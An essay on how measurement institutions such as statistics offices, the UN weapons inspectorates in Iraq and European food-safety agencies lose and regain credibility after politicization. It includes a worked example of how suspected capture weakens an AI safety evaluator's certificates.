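# How measurement institutions lose and regain credibility after politicization

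## What measurement institutions do and how politics can reach them

A measurement institution is a body whose main product is a finding, figure, standard or certificate that other people rely on and cannot easily reproduce. National statistics offices are the most familiar kind, but others include food-safety agencies, weapons inspectorates, the bodies that write encryption standards, and the government centres that have tested AI models since 2023. Some of these bodies issue certifications, which are official findings on whether something passes a stated threshold. For an AI model, the threshold may concern a dangerous capability, one that could cause severe harm, such as substantial help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

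People rely on such findings because they usually have no alternative. A household can track its own grocery bill but cannot measure the prices of everything a country buys. Aragão and Linsi (2022) point out in *Many shades of wrong* that only national governments hold the raw data behind figures for growth, inflation and deficits, and that the same governments want those figures to look good. Publishing more detail is of limited help. The historian Theodore Porter observed in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996) that American shareholders regularly receive audited accounts, but very few know how to read them. Outside replication, in which people the institution does not control repeat the measurement, is often expensive and sometimes illegal, so everyone who cannot do it has to decide whether to believe the institution.

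### Accuracy, credibility and trust in government

Accuracy is how close a finding comes to the truth. Credibility is how much an audience treats an institution's findings as evidence, and it can differ between audiences. In monthly US surveys from June to September 2025, 37% of adults agreed that federal statistics are generally accurate, compared with 64% of those who use the data at least quarterly, according to the American Statistical Association's *Federal Data Use and Perspectives on Federal Statistics* (2025).

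Neither of these is the same as trust in government. A statistics office can keep its credibility even when most people do not trust the government, as in Britain. In a 2023 survey for the UK Statistics Authority, which oversees official statistics there, 87% of people with an opinion trusted the Office for National Statistics (ONS), and 72% agreed that its figures were free of political interference. In the same survey, 68% disagreed that the government presents statistics honestly. Among people who distrusted ONS figures, the most common reason was that politicians misrepresent them. Research Live's *UK public more at home in local areas, ONS data shows* reports that 29.2% of the public trusted the government in March 2026, according to the ONS's own polling.

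A measurement institution can keep its credibility while its work gets worse. The UK Statistics Authority's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026) acknowledges that an independent review by Robert Devereux in 2025 concluded that the Office for National Statistics had deep-seated problems. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, quoted in Holly Rodgers's research review for Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation, has called more trust, taken alone, "a stupid aim", because people should trust the trustworthy more and the rest less. People who distrust a bad number are judging well, and there is some evidence that the public can do this. The UCLA Anderson Review, summarizing research, reports that governments that fake their statistics may not always fool people.

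### The routes of politicization

Politicians fund and supervise most measurement institutions, so some political involvement is normal. *What Is Political Interference in Federal Statistics?* (2010), by former US Census Bureau director Kenneth Prewitt, treats political involvement as interference when it is politically motivated and suppresses an agency's best judgement on how to measure something, keeps the agency from using state-of-the-art science, or insists on clearing a major product before release. A statement published by the House Oversight Democrats explains the idea with a fighter plane. Congress decides whether the country needs the plane, and later whether to send it into a war zone, but engineers build it without congressional meddling.

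Politicization, broadly defined, occurs when people with a stake in the result pressure an institution over what it measures, how it measures it, who does the work, or whether it publishes the findings.

The most visible way for a government to interfere with a measurement institution is to replace its staff. President Donald Trump dismissed the commissioner of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics in August 2025. The American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at a Crossroads* (2025) points out that the commissioner has no role in calculating the numbers. Another way is to change the method, as Argentina's government did with its consumer price index after 2007. A government can also withhold unaltered figures or change when it releases them. During the Covid pandemic, Brazil delayed its daily release until after the evening news and then withdrew the running totals of cases and deaths,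 according to the economics newsletter Platypus Economics.

An organization with a different mission can also influence a measurement institution secretly, which is harder to detect. The US National Security Agency, which both makes and breaks codes, supplied a random number generator for a civilian standard in the 2000s. Cryptographers came to suspect that the generator contained a backdoor, a hidden weakness that lets whoever planted it defeat a security system.

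Politicians can also do harm by publicly attacking an institution without interfering in its work. Trump called federal unemployment figures "phony" as a candidate in 2016, when he had no power over the people who compiled them. In *Census 2000*, Prewitt (1999) warned that leaders who call one bureau untrustworthy invite doubt about other statistics, including consumer prices, unemployment and gross domestic product.

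The usual defence is legal independence, which means that the law protects an institution's staff, budget, methods and publication dates. The National Academies' *Principles and Practices for a Federal Statistical Agency* (2021) recommends a separate appropriation from Congress, since a parent department that controls an agency's funding can put slow pressure on it that outsiders cannot see. Legal independence works well against the first three routes. It does little against influence that nobody has noticed, and it does not stop politicians from making accusations.

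### Capture and incompetence

An institution is captured when it reports what an interested party wants, whether that party is a government, an intelligence agency or an industry. Politicization is pressure that an institution may resist, while capture means that pressure from some party has worked. An industry can capture an institution without help from ministers by funding the studies, supplying the data or offering the staff their next jobs. The public seems to consider who pays scientists when deciding whether to trust them. The Oxford Scientist's *Public Attitudes to Science Survey 2025* reports that in a 2025 British survey, 87% trusted scientists who work in universities, 69% trusted those in government and 48% trusted those in private companies.

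Unlike politicization, incompetence involves no interested party. Rodgers recounts that Britain's former Statistics Commission divided trustworthiness into quality and probity. Quality means the figures are reliable and their producers explain the weaknesses. Probity means nobody has altered, concealed or delayed the figures to suit a policy. Britain's recent problems are mostly with quality. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *State of the Statistical System 2026* (2026) describes continuing concerns about survey response, and a rise over two years in the number of statistics that have lost their official accreditation.

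Outsiders cannot tell from a bad figure alone whether it came from honest error or manipulation, but the pattern of errors offers a clue. Honest mistakes should fall on both sides of the truth, while manipulated figures lean in the direction somebody wanted. Aragão and Linsi review research that applies this principle. First estimates of public debt in European Union countries tend to be lower than the final ones. Developing countries' reported incomes cluster around the World Bank thresholds that decide who gets aid. Signs of manipulation are stronger before elections. Most of these biases are modest, however, and a pattern across many countries cannot prove that any one office manipulated its figures. The two causes also overlap, since a government that underfunds a statistics office will get worse statistics even if it never asks for them.

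### The objection from science studies

Scholars who study how science works in public life doubt that any measurement starts out free of politics, though the discussion so far seems to assume it does. In *Judgment Under Siege*, the legal scholar Sheila Jasanoff (2005) writes that the work of science has arguably never been wholly distinct from that of politics.

Her main example is cancer. In the 1970s US agencies had to decide which chemicals were dangerous before the harm appeared, with incomplete evidence. They assumed that no dose is safe, that risk falls in a straight line from high doses to low ones, and that people are as vulnerable as the most sensitive test animals. Industry called these assumptions scientifically untenable. But any alternative would also have been a choice, with more risk for the public and less cost for manufacturers. In 1983 the National Research Council issued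 an influential report that described risk assessment as purely technical, and separate from the economic and social decisions involved in managing risks. Background studies for the report found that assessment involved value judgements too.

Jasanoff adds that talk of pure science can itself be a political tool. In 2003 the White House budget office proposed external peer review, under its own supervision, of the science behind major regulations. The plan would have covered 200 or more draft documents a year. The office presented it in terms of quality and objectivity, but it would have moved the final say on the review from the regulatory agencies to the White House. The first draft treated experts with agency funding, but not those with corporate funding, as having a potential conflict of interest. About two-thirds of the 187 written comments were critical, and the office narrowed the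 plan in 2004.

Jasanoff therefore examines how an institution is tied to politics and to whom its experts answer. By her account, countries settle this differently. The British look for individuals with a record of sound judgement and public service, the Germans for committees that represent every recognized viewpoint, and the Americans for professional standing and detachment. The American ideal is easy to discredit, which may be why accusations of capture arise in the United States with a regularity she finds in no other modern democracy.

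Porter argues that institutions rely so heavily on numbers and fixed rules because of distrust. A close-knit group can work by shared judgement, but a body that must convince strangers needs procedures that seem to leave no room for opinion. He calls quantification "a technology of distance". His best example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways. From 1936 the law required the Corps to show that the benefits of a flood-control project exceeded the costs. Electricity companies and railroads, which disliked public competition, sent people to congressional hearings to challenge its calculations. Then the Corps and a rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, both wanted to build a dam on the Kings River in California. They counted benefits differently and got contradictory results. Congress backed one agency and President Franklin Roosevelt the other. After more than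 a decade of open conflict, uniform methods looked like the only way to avoid a repeat.

Rules make an institution easier to defend but sometimes less informative. American accountants argued in the 1920s and 1930s that numbers alone often mislead and that the public would do better to rely on professional judgement. They largely lost the argument, and legal accounts can still be thoroughly misleading. Pressure from interested parties does not always do damage. In Porter's history, the hostile railroads and utilities made the Corps explain its methods.

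If Jasanoff and Porter are right, and on the history they are persuasive, measurements already contained values, so "politicization" cannot mean that values have entered them. It can still mean something narrower. Holman and Wilholt, in *The new demarcation problem* (2022), urge philosophers to stop debating whether science can be free of values and to work out which influences are legitimate. In the abstract for a talk of the same title, Holman distinguishes weighing possible errors in the light of values, which is inevitable, from distorting the research itself. Where to draw that line in practice is disputed. *No One Solution to the "New Demarcation Problem"* (2022), which draws on fifty years of environmental and health policy, suggests that no single test will fit every kind of science advice.

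A rough test for politicization in measurement institutions is whether the choice of method depended on the result. An agency that announces in advance that it will assume no dose is safe is setting policy. It has made a value judgement that others can see and contest, and that binds the agency whichever chemical it assesses next. A minister who asks for a new method after seeing the number is politicizing the measurement, even if the new method is also in the textbook.

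The test leaves a wide grey area that governments use. Aragão and Linsi studied episodes in Argentina, Brazil and Greece and sorted manipulation into four types. A government can publish a figure that its statisticians know to be wrong, supply a convenient guess where nobody knows the true value, switch to a legitimate method that gives a more favourable answer, or take an indirect step that improves a correctly calculated figure. The first type, outright falsification, was rare. Governments can have enormous room for the other types. One study in their review valued foreign investors' stakes in unlisted Danish companies by the various methods that international guidelines accept, and got results from 22% to 156% of Denmark's gross domestic product.

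### What suspicion does to a certificate: an illustration

Suspicion does harm even when it is mistaken. The simple calculation below gives a rough idea of how much, using numbers for a hypothetical evaluator.

Suppose that one AI system in five is unsafe. An honest evaluator makes some mistakes: it clears 10% of unsafe systems and 95% of safe ones. A captured evaluator clears everything. Of 1,000 systems, 200 are unsafe, and the honest evaluator clears 20 of those along with 760 of the 800 safe ones. A reader who is sure of its honesty can therefore put the chance that a cleared system is unsafe at 20 in 780, or 2.6%. For a reader who puts the probability of capture at *s*, the chance becomes

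(0.02 + 0.18*s*) / (0.78 + 0.22*s*).

| Reader's suspicion of capture | Chance that a cleared system is unsafe | Chance that a system with an "unsafe" verdict is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.6% | 82% |
| 30% | 8.7% | 82% |
| 100% | 20% | no such verdict expected |

A 30% suspicion more than triples the risk that the reader must assume after a clearance, even though the evaluator's tests are as good as before. At 100%, the certificate is worthless because the reader must still assume the original risk of one in five.

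The right-hand column hardly changes because only an honest evaluator issues "unsafe" verdicts in this example. Out of 1,000 systems, it gives that verdict to 180 unsafe ones and 40 safe ones, so the verdict is right about 82% of the time. A reader who suspects the evaluator is dishonest expects fewer "unsafe" verdicts but has no reason to trust them less.

This is why a report against interest, a finding unwelcome to whoever controls or funds the institution, is so persuasive. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers 1998) builds on a 1985 model by Randall Calvert to argue that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to dangers in a way that a neutral adviser cannot. Voters seem to reason similarly. *Media Bias and Influence* (Knight and Chiang 2008) found that a newspaper's endorsement of a Democrat moved fewer voters if the paper leaned left than if it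 was neutral or leaned right, with the reverse pattern for Republicans. The parallel is loose, because an endorsement is an opinion rather than a laboratory finding.

By the same arithmetic, an unbroken run of favorable results should make a reader more suspicious of the evaluator. If the systems are chosen at random, a reader who starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that the evaluator is dishonest should raise that to about 35% after one clearance and about 84% after ten in a row. A reader who overestimates how many systems are bad would therefore become suspicious of an honest evaluator that was testing good ones.

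Unwelcome verdicts can also lose credibility when readers suspect capture. A captured evaluator may condemn a few systems to look independent. If it condemned one in ten at random, a reader who saw a 30% chance of capture could expect an "unsafe" verdict to be right only about 72% of the time. A captured evaluator may also serve a party that wants a rival's product to fail, which makes its "unsafe" verdicts the less credible ones. Readers therefore need to know which result the interested party wanted.

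### How to measure credibility

Surveys are the most common measure of public trust, and they are cheap to repeat but easy to read too much into. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the share of Americans expressing trust in federal data had fallen from 57% in June 2025 to 52% in September. The American Statistical Association, whose survey it was, found that a change of that size could be chance (p = 0.11). There was stronger evidence of a decline in the share who agreed that the statistics are generally accurate, which fell from 40% to 32% (p = 0.01). The association's *Assessing and Monitoring the Health of Federal Statistics* put trust at 51% a year later, still not statistically different from the starting point, which the association now puts at 55%.

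Many respondents to such surveys have no settled view. In the 2025 rounds, 42% said they were not familiar with the federal statistical agencies, and 47% neither agreed nor disagreed that the figures are accurate. The British figure of 87% excludes everyone who answered "don't know". Low response rates are another concern. The American Statistical Association's *AmeriSpeak Panel Study of Perspectives on Federal Statistics* (2026) reports rates between 2.3% and 3.3% for the US survey from June to December 2025. People who distrust official data may well be less willing to help produce it.

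Market prices come from people with money at stake. If investors think a government understates inflation, they should pay less for its inflation-linked bonds, which compensate them according to the official index. But bond prices also reflect the fear of default and the ease of selling the bond, which are hard to separate from doubts about the index. A contract that pays out on the official figure also gives traders a reason to predict that figure, whether or not it is accurate. And most findings, such as those of a pesticide assessment, have no market where people trade on whether they are sound.

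The third measure is whether users adopt the institution's product or replace it. It is based on the behaviour of the people who know the product best, but it is a weak measure where users have no choice. A pension tied by law to the official price index will keep rising with it even after economists stop believing the index, and companies will submit to a regulator's test because they cannot sell without it. Replacement is also slow, because someone must first build the alternative. Engineers who can swap one encryption method for another can show their distrust much more easily than citizens with a single national statistics office.

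## Weapons inspectors in Iraq, 1991 to 2004

After a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, the UN Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. Resolution 687 ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. The Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to verify this, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected Iraq's nuclear programme. Iraq could not freely export its oil until the inspectors could report that the weapons were gone. UNSCOM's first chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, recalls in Yale-UN Oral History's *Rolf Ekeus* (2000) that he expected a quick technical job, because Iraq stood to earn at least $15 billion a year by cooperating.

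### Counting weapons

Under the inspection system, Iraq was to declare its weapons, UNSCOM was to verify the declaration, and the weapons were then to go under international supervision. According to UNSCOM's own account, circulated in *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (Türk and van Walsum, 1999), inspectors analysed the declarations, visited sites, interviewed people who had worked on the weapons, studied Iraqi documents and asked other governments for information. The burden of proof lay with Iraq. Ekeus says UNSCOM treated Iraq as guilty until proven innocent, while the IAEA, used to friendly relations with its member governments, presumed innocence.

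UNSCOM's main method was the material balance. Inspectors took the number of weapons Iraq had bought or made, subtracted those they could confirm had been used or destroyed, and looked at what was left. For example, Iraq had imported 819 Scud missiles from the Soviet Union. UNSCOM asked Israel and the coalition how many had landed on them during the war, demanded to see the orders for any test launch, and tried to confirm the destruction of the rest. By 1999 it had accounted for 817, according to the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim, who led a review of the inspections (Amorim (1999), in *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels Established*).

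A discrepancy in a material balance is hard to interpret. Iraq had secretly destroyed large quantities of weapons in 1991, so a missing shell might be hidden, might no longer exist, or might be a clerk's mistake. In July 1998 inspectors found an Iraqi document showing that the country had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared, but Iraqi officials took the document back. Iraq also said it had lost 550 shells of mustard agent shortly after the war and that their contents would have decayed. UNSCOM kept pursuing the matter because a dozen mustard shells it recovered in 1997 and 1998 held agent that was still 94% to 97% pure.

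UNSCOM had become wary of its own favourable findings after August 1995, when General Hussein Kamal, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, left the country and Iraq then handed over a large cache of documents. The documents showed that Iraq had misled the inspectors for four years, and UNSCOM had to revise favourable conclusions it had already reported to the Council. It could never draw up a balance for biological weapons because it had no firm figure for either side of it.

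### Borrowed staff and borrowed intelligence

The Security Council kept UNSCOM out of the ordinary UN budget so that the General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, could not steer it. The money came from voluntary contributions and frozen Iraqi assets, and later from Iraqi oil. Governments lent most of the staff and kept paying them. Each expert signed a contract to report only to the chairman, and Ekeus thinks most of them kept to it. These arrangements protected UNSCOM from the Assembly but left it dependent on the few governments that had weapons experts and spy satellites to lend.

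Iraq's concealment made UNSCOM more dependent on foreign intelligence. Ekeus describes truck convoys that moved evidence around the country, avoiding the roads the inspectors took. To track them, UNSCOM used American satellites, tips from foreign intelligence services, and a U-2 reconnaissance plane leased from the United States and flown by an American pilot formally under UN command. Ekeus also had his staff listen to Iraqi communications, because the Iraqis were eavesdropping on the inspectors. He insists that this was a multinational effort not led by the United States. Other civilian bodies have faced the same difficulty when only an intelligence agency had the knowledge they needed, including the one that took encryption advice from the National Security Agency and those that now test AI models on classified subjects.

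On 6 January 1999 The Washington Post and The Boston Globe reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's work to spy on Saddam's security services, and that the information had helped it choose bombing targets the month before. Arms Control Today wrote that UNSCOM's credibility "may have been fatally undermined". On 8 January *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) described how the United States had intermittently monitored the coded radio traffic of Saddam's innermost guard for nearly three years, using equipment that UN inspectors had secretly installed. American officials called the intelligence a byproduct of the inspections (Lippman and Goshko, 1999, *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*).

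In March a more damaging story appeared, which Springer summarizes in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. American technicians had installed equipment to relay pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras, and had allegedly hidden antennas in it to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. They did this without telling UNSCOM, and the messages had nothing to do with banned weapons. The Clinton administration confirmed the other operation, the radio monitoring, but the story of the hidden antennas came from unnamed officials, and the White House refused to discuss it.

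UNSCOM's leaders defended their use of intelligence and denied that they had worked for Washington. "Are we spies? Absolutely not!" said Richard Butler, the Australian who succeeded Ekeus in 1997, according to RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999). Ekeus said that any undercover operation inside UNSCOM would have been "stupid beyond belief", because it gave Russia and others a reason to attack the commission. By 2002 he was blunter about American pressure, telling an interviewer that the United States had wanted to track Saddam's movements and that there had been attempts to provoke crises that could justify military action, BBC News reported. The former inspector Scott Ritter claims in his book that the CIA began placing spies on inspection teams about a year after the war and helped to plan some of the largest inspections, according to *CIA Was With UN in Iraq for Years* (Shenon, 1999).

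Critics on the Security Council objected to more than spying. The United Nations' *Security Council Establishes New Monitoring Commission for Iraq Adopting Resolution 1284 (1999)* (1999) records their speeches. China's ambassador said UNSCOM had misled the Council and had pulled out of Iraq without asking it. Malaysia's ambassador blamed a report by Butler for setting off the American and British bombing of December 1998. Russia's ambassador said the inspectors had never produced specific proof of an Iraqi threat.

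The inspectors left Iraq on 16 December 1998, after months of Iraqi obstruction and three weeks before the first of these newspaper reports, so the dates do not quite fit the view that espionage destroyed UNSCOM. The reports did damage the inspectors' chance of going back. In *Shifting Priorities*, an interview with Scoblic and Rice (2000), Ekeus says that UNSCOM failed only because the Security Council stopped being united behind it. He has an interest in that explanation, since it clears the organization he built, but it is plausible because France, Russia and China wanted an end to sanctions regardless of any espionage.

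### The redesign

In January 1999 the Council asked Amorim to chair a panel on how to get inspectors back into Iraq. Fourteen of its 20 members came from UNSCOM or the IAEA, so it was partly a review by insiders. It concluded that "the bulk of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes has been eliminated", but that important questions remained, above all about biological weapons. The panel wanted the UN to employ more of the inspectors directly, intelligence to flow only from governments to inspectors, and political comment to be left to the Council. To reduce the inspectors' dependence on others, it recommended that they have more laboratory capacity of their own and be able to interpret aerial and satellite pictures themselves.

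The Security Council took most of 1999 to agree on a replacement for UNSCOM. Resolution 1284, passed on 17 December, created the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Its staff would be international civil servants under Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids them to take instructions from any government. A College of Commissioners would advise the chairman on major decisions and on reports to the Council. Eleven members voted in favour and none against, but Malaysia and three of the five permanent members (China, France and Russia) abstained. Secretary-General Kofi Annan nominated Ekeus as chairman, but the Council would not accept him and settled on Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA.

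UNMOVIC's *Organizational plan for the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission* (2000) specified that the UN would pay the staff and that governments could lend experts free of charge only in special circumstances and with Blix's express approval. Only Blix and a single office would receive intelligence from governments, and the head of that office would share sensitive material only with people whom Blix named. The one-way rule still allowed inspectors to tell an intelligence service what kind of information would interest them, and a good analyst can learn something from such a request. The change also meant a loss of experience, since about two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had already left.

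Ekeus doubted that any of this was necessary. He told Scoblic and Rice that lent staff had been cheap and expert, and that their contracts imposed the same duties as those of other UN field staff. He worried more about the polite wording of the new resolution, which did not mention the destruction of weapons. Routine monitoring had never caused much trouble with Iraq. The confrontations came when inspectors searched undeclared sites, and a chairman who wanted to avoid conflict could order fewer of those searches.

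Iraq was not persuaded either, and kept UNMOVIC out for almost three years. It let inspectors in only in November 2002, when it faced the prospect of an American invasion and the Council had unanimously passed a tougher resolution, 1441. The redesign may have made UNMOVIC more acceptable to other governments, but it did not by itself get inspectors into Iraq.

### What the inspectors found

The inspections lasted less than four months. UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites and the IAEA carried out 237 at 148 sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (2003). More than a hundred of those sites were new to the inspectors. UNMOVIC gave no notice of its visits and found no convincing evidence that the Iraqis knew when it was coming, according to its February report, published by the Acronym Institute. UNMOVIC asked to interview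 54 scientists in private but interviewed only 14.

UNMOVIC was strict with Iraq. It ruled the country's Al Samoud 2 missiles illegal and supervised the destruction of 72 of them. It also found 231 banned missile engines and some empty chemical warheads, but no stockpiles.

The IAEA went further and rejected specific claims that the US government had used to argue for war. One concerned documents about a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. The agency compared their format, contents and signatures with real correspondence from Niger's government, and on 7 March 2003 its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that they were "not authentic". His statement, IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, also covers high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to import, supposedly for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The agency traced the tubes' specifications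 to measurements Iraqi engineers had taken from imported rockets before 1987, and to repeated revisions by committees. It concluded that the tubes were for rockets.

The UN withdrew its inspectors on 18 March, and the war began the next day. In his last briefing, that June, Blix said that UNMOVIC had found no evidence of continuing weapons programmes or significant quantities of banned items, apart from the missiles (Blix, 2003, *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council*). The list of unaccounted-for items had not become shorter, but he warned against assuming that an item existed because it was unaccounted for.

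The Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team that searched the country after the invasion, settled most of these questions in the autumn of 2004. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons and ended its nuclear programme in 1991, and had no significant stockpiles when the war began. It found only a small number of old chemical munitions. The group also judged that Saddam hoped to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended, and it found designs for long-range missiles that the inspectors had missed. The inspectors had therefore been largely right, and the items they could not account for were mostly weapons that no longer existed.

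### Credible to whom?

The inspectors' credibility held up well among specialists, even inside the US government. CIA's *Iraq* (2003), a memo dated 11 March, does not dispute the IAEA's conclusion about the Niger documents. It adds that the United States had itself expressed concern about the documents when it handed them over in February.

The evidence about other states is weaker. France, Russia and Germany cited the inspectors' progress when they asked for more time, and Russia had been one of UNSCOM's harshest critics. But all three opposed the war anyway, so they had reason to praise findings that supported their position. The unanimous vote for Resolution 1441 is slightly better evidence because it came before anyone knew what the inspectors would find.

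The inspectors did not persuade the US government, whose view mattered most. President George W. Bush was sceptical of ElBaradei's report and refused to give the inspectors more time, according to Infoplease's *Mohamed ElBaradei, 2003 News* (2003). After the invasion, a US government news service still ran Blix's final report under the headline *Blix Says U.N. Weapons Inspections "Produced Little" Prior to War* (Aita 2003).

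Governments could fully trust the inspectors and still disagree about whether Iraq had hidden weapons. Suppose one government is 90% sure that Iraq has hidden stockpiles, another is 30% sure, and both think inspectors would have an 80% chance of finding them. If the inspectors find nothing, the first government should lower its estimate to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.10), or 64%, and the second should lower its estimate to about 8%. If the chance of finding hidden weapons is only 50%, the first government should still be 82% sure. Assuming such a low chance of detection was not absurd after the deceptions of 1991 to 1995.

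That defence does not work for the Niger documents, because the IAEA reached a definite result and the CIA accepted it. The invasion went ahead eight days after the memo. The finding was credible, but people who accepted it did not let it change what they did. UNMOVIC's rules on staff and intelligence could reduce the suspicion that outsiders were writing its reports, but they gave it no say over how much doubt a government would tolerate before going to war, which Amorim's panel had called "a policy judgement".

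## Food and pesticide safety science in Europe, 1996 to 2026

Unlike the weapons inspectors in Iraq, who needed to convince a few governments, a food safety agency has to convince the whole public, and it can rarely promise that a risk is zero. Britain learned how badly this can go wrong with bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, a fatal brain disease that British vets identified in cattle in 1986.

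### Mad cow disease

BSE spread through cattle feed that contained protein from the remains of other cattle. Nobody knew whether people could catch it from beef. The government's advisers thought it would probably behave like scrapie, a similar disease of sheep that does not appear to infect people, and they judged the risk to humans remote. The government still took precautions, including a 1989 ban on brain, spinal cord and some other cattle offal in human food. Meanwhile, ministers told the public that beef was safe. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras.

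On 20 March 1996 the British government announced that BSE had probably passed to humans. Doctors had found a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, in ten unusually young patients. By October 2000, when an inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips published its report, more than 80 people had died or were dying.

According to the BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000), the government's mistake was to run a campaign of reassurance because it was preoccupied with preventing an alarmist reaction. Phillips did not find a cover-up. The government had not lied, because it believed that the risk was remote, and the agriculture ministry did not have a policy of favouring farmers over consumers.

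The campaign left out the uncertainty. Beef was safe provided that slaughterhouses removed the dangerous tissue, but some official statements omitted this condition, so people took them to mean that humans could not catch BSE. Over the years scientists came to doubt the comparison with scrapie. The government did not conceal their findings, but the BSE Inquiry found that it never told the public it had changed its view of the chance of human infection. It also did not explain the possible risk to humans to the people enforcing the precautions. Many of them believed that BSE was no threat to human life, so they applied the rules less rigorously.

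The ministry that promoted British farming also assured the public that beef was safe. When that reassurance proved wrong, many people felt betrayed, even though nobody had falsified a measurement.

### Taking advice away from the farming ministry

Britain's Food Standards Agency opened in April 2000, six months before Phillips reported. It answers to Parliament through health ministers, not the agriculture ministry, and the law lets it publish its advice. The European Union followed in 2002 with the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses risks and leaves decisions about them to the European Commission and national governments. The US National Research Council had made the same distinction between assessing and managing risk in 1983. Jasanoff's objection that assessment also involves value judgements applies to EFSA.

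This remedy does not quite address the fault that Phillips found. Moving advice out of the farming ministry protects against capture by farmers, but officials at an independent agency can be just as tempted to sound more certain than they are. The move still made sense, because the public could not tell that the ministry had not favoured farmers.

It is hard to say how much trust rose, because nobody had measured it properly beforehand. The health minister Hazel Blears told Parliament in July 2002 that the agriculture ministry had run no surveys like the agency's before 2000 (Hansard, 2002). In the agency's latest survey, 71% of consumers had heard of it, and about 80% of those trusted it. Concern about BSE fell from 61% in 2000 to 45% in 2002, according to Just Food's *UK consumer concern over food safety declines*. It was 16% in March 2010, though in a different survey, according to *Quarterly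 public attitudes tracker* (Atkinson, 2010). By then BSE had almost vanished from British herds, so people had less reason to worry, whatever they thought of the agency.

Comparisons with other countries are more encouraging. In *Science in Parliament* (2013), the agency's first chairman, John Krebs, cited a 2003 Norwegian study in which Britain had the highest confidence in food safety of six European countries. *Recuperating from BSE* (2006) tries to explain why the country at the centre of the crisis reported the highest trust. Its explanation covers supermarkets and consumers as well as the new agency, so the agency probably deserves only part of the credit.

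Later trust figures depended heavily on how the question was asked. In March 2010, 50% of people who had heard of the agency rated it as an organization they could trust, against about 80% in 2002. These figures are hard to compare because the agency had moved the question to another survey in 2008, with a different sample and question order. In the same 2010 survey, 63% said they were confident in the agency's work. In *Quarterly Public Attitudes Tracker*, a review for the agency, Bryson and Purdon (2010) traced much of this gap to the answer scales. The confidence question offered five worded answers, while the trust question used a seven-point scale that ran up to complete trust. Trust had dropped to 44% in December 2009 and recovered within three months, which the agency attributed to its survey methods.

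The agency's independence from the farming ministry did not end suspicions of bias. In 2005 a review it had commissioned from Brenda Dean, a Labour peer, concluded that the agency's support for genetically modified food and criticism of organic food had reduced confidence in its judgement and independence. The Independent's *Food watchdog is 'biased against organic food', says its own review* presents the finding as vindication of the newspaper's long campaign, but also notes that Dean was otherwise sympathetic to the agency.

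Some changes in trust have little to do with food. The University of Reading's *Trust in food authorities falls after Covid 19* reports that trust fell across 18 countries after the pandemic and that the researchers could find no reason specific to food. Confidence in food itself is high in Britain, where 94% of respondents to a 2024–25 Food Standards Agency survey were confident that the food they buy is safe, the highest share since the series began in 2020.

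### Why two agencies disagreed about glyphosate

EFSA's hardest test concerned glyphosate, the active ingredient in the weedkiller Roundup, which the American company Monsanto introduced in 1974. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". Its panel of 17 experts found limited evidence that glyphosate causes cancer in people, mainly non-Hodgkin lymphoma, and sufficient evidence that it does so in animals. They also found strong evidence that it can damage DNA and cause oxidative stress, both possible routes to cancer. That November EFSA concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a cancer hazard to humans. Experts from all participating EU countries except Sweden agreed.

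IARC and EFSA gave different answers to largely the same question, whether glyphosate is a carcinogenic hazard. The usual explanation, that IARC assesses hazard while EFSA assesses risk, is incomplete because EFSA rejected the hazard as well. A hazard is something that can cause harm under some circumstances, and risk is the chance that it will do so at the doses people actually encounter. IARC therefore puts red meat in the same category as glyphosate without implying that the two are equally dangerous. EU law requires a judgement on hazard because a pesticide classified as a known or presumed human carcinogen generally cannot be approved, even if exposure is low.

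IARC and EFSA had read different evidence. IARC uses only publicly available material, so that anyone can check its reasoning. EFSA also used studies that manufacturers had paid for and submitted to regulators, much as drug and vaccine regulators rely on companies' trials. Those studies followed standard protocols and gave EFSA more animal data, but outsiders could not read most of them.

The agencies also looked at different substances. Farmers spray commercial mixtures, which contain surfactants that help glyphosate enter the plant. IARC considered studies of both these mixtures and pure glyphosate. EFSA's conclusion was about pure glyphosate, because national authorities assess the commercial products. Some surfactants are more toxic than glyphosate, and in 2016 the EU banned one group of them, the polyethoxylated tallow amines, from glyphosate products. If a mixture damages DNA and pure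 glyphosate does not, both agencies could be right about what they examined.

Even when they had the same animal results, they interpreted those results differently. Suppose researchers give four groups of 50 mice no glyphosate, a low dose, a medium dose and a high dose, and find 0, 0, 1 and 3 kidney tumours. One method compares the high-dose group with the untreated mice. If glyphosate had no effect, all three tumours would fall in the high-dose group about 12% of the time, so the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level. A trend test uses all four groups and calculates how often chance alone would make tumours rise this steeply with dose. That would happen about 1.9% of the time, so the trend is significant.

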